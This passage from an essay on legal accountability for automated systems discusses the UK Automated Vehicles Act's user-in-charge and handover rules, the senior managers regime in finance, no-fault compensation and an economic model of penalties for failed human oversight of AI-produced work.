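A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped her. It would still have required fault but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies and public bodies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The formal notice followed that October, according to the reference list of *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), an economics paper on the same problem.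 Bauer reports that nothing has replaced the proposal. Claims against careless deployers therefore still depend on national law, which varies by country.

### Moving responsibility from the user to a company

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would make one company answerable for how Ruth's car drives. The government can authorise a self-driving car only if the car has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer. That company must be competent, reputable and financially sound, and it is responsible for keeping the car safe enough to drive itself. A public register lists the company, so the mechanic would not have to work out which of several suppliers to approach.

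While the car drives itself, Ruth is its "user-in-charge". Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, she is not criminally liable for how it drives. She still has to be awake, sober and licensed, and she is responsible for things the software does not control, such as unpaid tolls.

Her immunity can end after the car asks her to take over. The Act calls this request a transition demand and the time she has to respond the transition period. If the period is ten seconds, the result depends on what happens in it:

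- *The car hits the van after three seconds, and Ruth has not touched the controls.* She is immune, because the period has not ended.
- *Ruth grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into another car.* She is driving again, but she keeps her immunity if the accident resulted from what the car had done and she drove as well as a careful driver could in that situation.
- *The alarm sounds, Ruth ignores it, and the crash happens after 12 seconds.* She has lost her immunity, unless the crash happened because the car did not deal safely with her failure to respond.

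The last exception matters because decades of research on automation have shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly. Elish criticised certification standards for autopilots under which the failure was the pilot's alone once the allotted time had run out. The British Act instead requires the government to set rules under which cars will cope safely when nobody responds.

A car that gave Ruth a transition period of only three seconds would probably break these rules too, because the period must be long enough for her to prepare and take control. But no British rule specifies how long that is. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the government's call for evidence, cites a United Nations standard for automated lane-keeping that sets a minimum of ten seconds. It notes that a newer draft standard would leave manufacturers to justify their own figure. The UK government's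 consultation on safety principles for automated vehicles leaves the handover to later rules.

Ruth also has to prove in court that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence is the car's record of when it sounded the alarm, and the company may hold that record. Sub-postmasters accused on the evidence of Horizon had a similar difficulty. The government is considering a requirement to keep such data for 39 months and share it with insurers. Ruth's lawyer would need it too, and the rules ought to guarantee access.

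If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the government can order the company to prevent a repetition, compensate road users or pay a penalty, without having to show that the company was careless. If a careful driver might have done the same as the car, there may be no infraction and no penalty. The company does not take on the criminal liability that Ruth avoids, so it cannot be convicted of careless driving.

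The mechanic's compensation comes from another statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) describes as already in force. When an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, which may be the manufacturer. Ruth could also claim for her own injuries.

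Most of this is still a plan. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The minister responsible published a draft for consultation in June (Lightwood, 2026), and CMS (2026) expects the Act to be fully in operation in the second half of 2027. Until then, someone in Britain who reads the news while her car steers itself is still legally the driver.

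### Naming a manager

Penalizing a company doesn't settle who inside it should answer. Britain addressed this problem in banking after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, which is the problem of many hands. Since March 2016, senior managers at banks have needed a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. The rules have covered insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019.

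If a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but it must prove that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament had first voted to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it repealed that provision before it took effect.

One of the few fines shows how the regime might work for AI. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which a sister company had built and ran. The system failed, and many customers could not get into their accounts. In 2022 the regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. Abarca had to answer for relying on someone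 else's assurance about a system he had not built. The head of the fraud unit relied on the same kind of assurance when she approved the benefits software.

It is less clear whether the regime has changed how managers behave. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's own evaluation (2020), about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but they were answering their regulator and there was no comparison group. The small number of fines could mean that managers have become more careful or that they have little to fear. In the other well-known early case, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, which they could probably have punished under the old rules.

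The regime remains in force, though in July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to make it less burdensome. It does not cover car makers. If it did, the company would have had to record, before selling Ruth's car, which manager was responsible for how the car hands over control. That manager would then have had a strong reason to ask how often the car gave people only three seconds to take over.

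The Automated Vehicles Act contains a much narrower version of this idea. The government may require a company to nominate an individual responsible for the information it provides. If the company gives false safety information or withholds required information, the nominated person commits the same offence unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A separate offence carries up to 14 years if the concealed risk leads to a death or serious injury. Senior managers are guilty only if they consented to or connived in the company's offence.

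Suppose the company's tests had shown warnings of three seconds, but the company reported that drivers always had ten. The nominated person might go to prison while the executive who set the release date was never charged. The nominated person has to consent to the role, but a junior compliance officer may find it hard to refuse. The finance regime protects against this better because the regulator approves the people who take on these responsibilities and looks for them near the top of the firm. Without a similar check, the nominated person at a car company could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

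### When the victim gets money but no answer

The British insurance rule would get the mechanic paid quickly. But he might receive £1 million and never learn why the car detected the van so late, and nobody at the company would have to explain it. An insurer's payment may provide even less accountability than the benefits agency's £900, because the insurer had no part in the decision.

The insurer has a reason to investigate, since it can recover its £1 million if the manufacturer was at fault, and it has the money and expertise to do so. But it wants repayment, and the two companies can settle privately without giving the mechanic an explanation. A lawsuit based on fault can produce a fuller account, as the trial over Naibel Benavides's death did. That trial came six years after the crash, however, and most lawsuits settle before anyone testifies.

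New Zealand separates compensation from accountability. Since 1974 a public fund has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and injured people mostly cannot sue for compensation. Patients who want an account of what went wrong can complain to a Health and Disability Commissioner, who investigates. Marie Bismark and colleagues studied such complaints in *Accountability sought by patients following adverse events from medical care* (2006) and found that many more of the patients wanted an explanation or a change that would protect others than wanted the doctor punished.

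This is a good reply to the objection. If a fund or an insurer pays without asking about fault, the victim can eat and pay rent while somebody else investigates. But it would be wrong to treat the payment as the end of the matter. The Automated Vehicles Act partly avoids this by obliging the government to inquire into crashes that may call for action against the company, though the mechanic would still need somebody to send him the findings.

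### Whether heavy penalties backfire

The opposite worry is that people who face heavy penalties will protect themselves instead of doing their jobs well. Suppose the benefits agency fines its caseworker £5,000 for each wrongful suspension and £100 for each fraud he lets through. If the chance that a claimant is cheating is *p*, confirming the flag costs him (1 − *p*) × £5,000 on average and rejecting it costs *p* × £100. He loses less by confirming only if

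*p* > 5,000 / (5,000 + 100) ≈ 0.98.

He will therefore reject almost every flag, even when he finds strong evidence of fraud. If the fines were £50 and £1, he would still need to be 98 per cent sure. The imbalance between the fines distorts his decisions, and their size affects how much he cares and whether he stays in the job.

Medicine provides evidence of this kind of defensiveness. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. When states passed laws that directly reduced doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 per cent with no substantial effect on deaths or complications, so some of the earlier treatment had apparently protected doctors more than patients.

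Penalties can also drive companies away. In the 1980s several American manufacturers stopped making whooping cough vaccine after a wave of lawsuits. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose, and requiring doctors to report certain harmful reactions. Penalties could similarly deprive people of useful self-driving cars or AI agents, though the companies that make them may exaggerate this risk because it is a convenient argument against any penalty.

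Both problems are good reasons to penalize whoever can reduce the risk. A car company that faces a penalty can redesign its alarm or make its cars brake earlier. Ruth can only stop using the feature or keep watching the road, which leaves her little reason to use it. For a caseworker who has 72 seconds for each file, the easiest protection is to reject everything or resign.

People who expect punishment are also less likely to report what went wrong. The Automated Vehicles Act lets the government question a company's employees, and prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against the person who gave them. Exceptions include prosecutions for withholding safety information. An engineer could therefore admit designing a poor alarm without the answer being used to prosecute her, but she might hesitate to admit hiding the test results.

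### A model of penalties for failed oversight

Penalties can also come from a contract. Bauer's economic model concerns companies that sell AI-produced work, such as legal advice or an audit, and promise that competent people stand behind it. It asks how large a penalty courts will let such a company agree to pay if the work fails. It starts from these assumptions:

1. A client cannot see whether the company still employs people who can catch the AI's mistakes.
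2. A promise to pay a large sum if the work fails can be evidence that it does, because a company without such people would have to pay too often.
3. The client cannot prove every failure, so the promised sum has to exceed her loss.
4. Courts will enforce more than her loss only if the promise protects a legitimate interest. Judges would treat human oversight as such an interest only where promises of this kind really do distinguish good companies from bad ones.

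The third assumption gives a minimum. Let *q* be the share of failures the client could prove if the AI that checks the work were independent of the AI that produced it. Let *s* be the fraction of those she misses because both use the same underlying model and make the same mistakes. The promised sum must then be at least

1 / (*q* × (1 − *s*))

times her loss. If *q* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.4, this is 1 / (0.8 × 0.6), or about 2.1.

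The fourth assumption makes the law depend on what people expect of it. If companies and clients expect courts to award only the actual loss, no promise is large enough to prove anything, so judges see no interest to protect and award only that loss. If people expect courts to enforce promises to pay four times the loss, the promises do prove something, so judges enforce them. With Bauer's figures for England, the tipping point is about 1.8 times the loss. Expectations above that rise towards four times the loss, and expectations below it fall to the actual loss.

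A shortage of insurance could cause the same fall, because a company's promise is worth only as much as the company can pay. In January 2026, insurers began to exclude generative AI from some policies. Bauer simulates a shock in which companies can afford only 1.5 times the loss. If the shock lasts three periods or more, expectations drop below the tipping point and do not recover in the simulation, even after insurers return.

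Nobody has tested this theory. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human oversight as a legitimate interest of this kind. Bauer took the figures from legal sources and an earlier paper rather than estimating them from data, and discloses running a compliance firm. The fourth assumption is the most doubtful, since a judge might think human oversight worth protecting even where contracts had so far failed to secure it.

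The model suggests that a huge penalty is useless against a company that cannot pay it, which supports Britain's requirement that the company behind a self-driving car be financially sound. It does not show whether penalties make operators defensive, because the operators in it face none. The problem it describes may also be easy to avoid. Bauer accepts that companies and clients could rewrite their contracts so that the rule on penalties does not apply, for example by agreeing on a low basic fee and a large bonus if the work proves sound.
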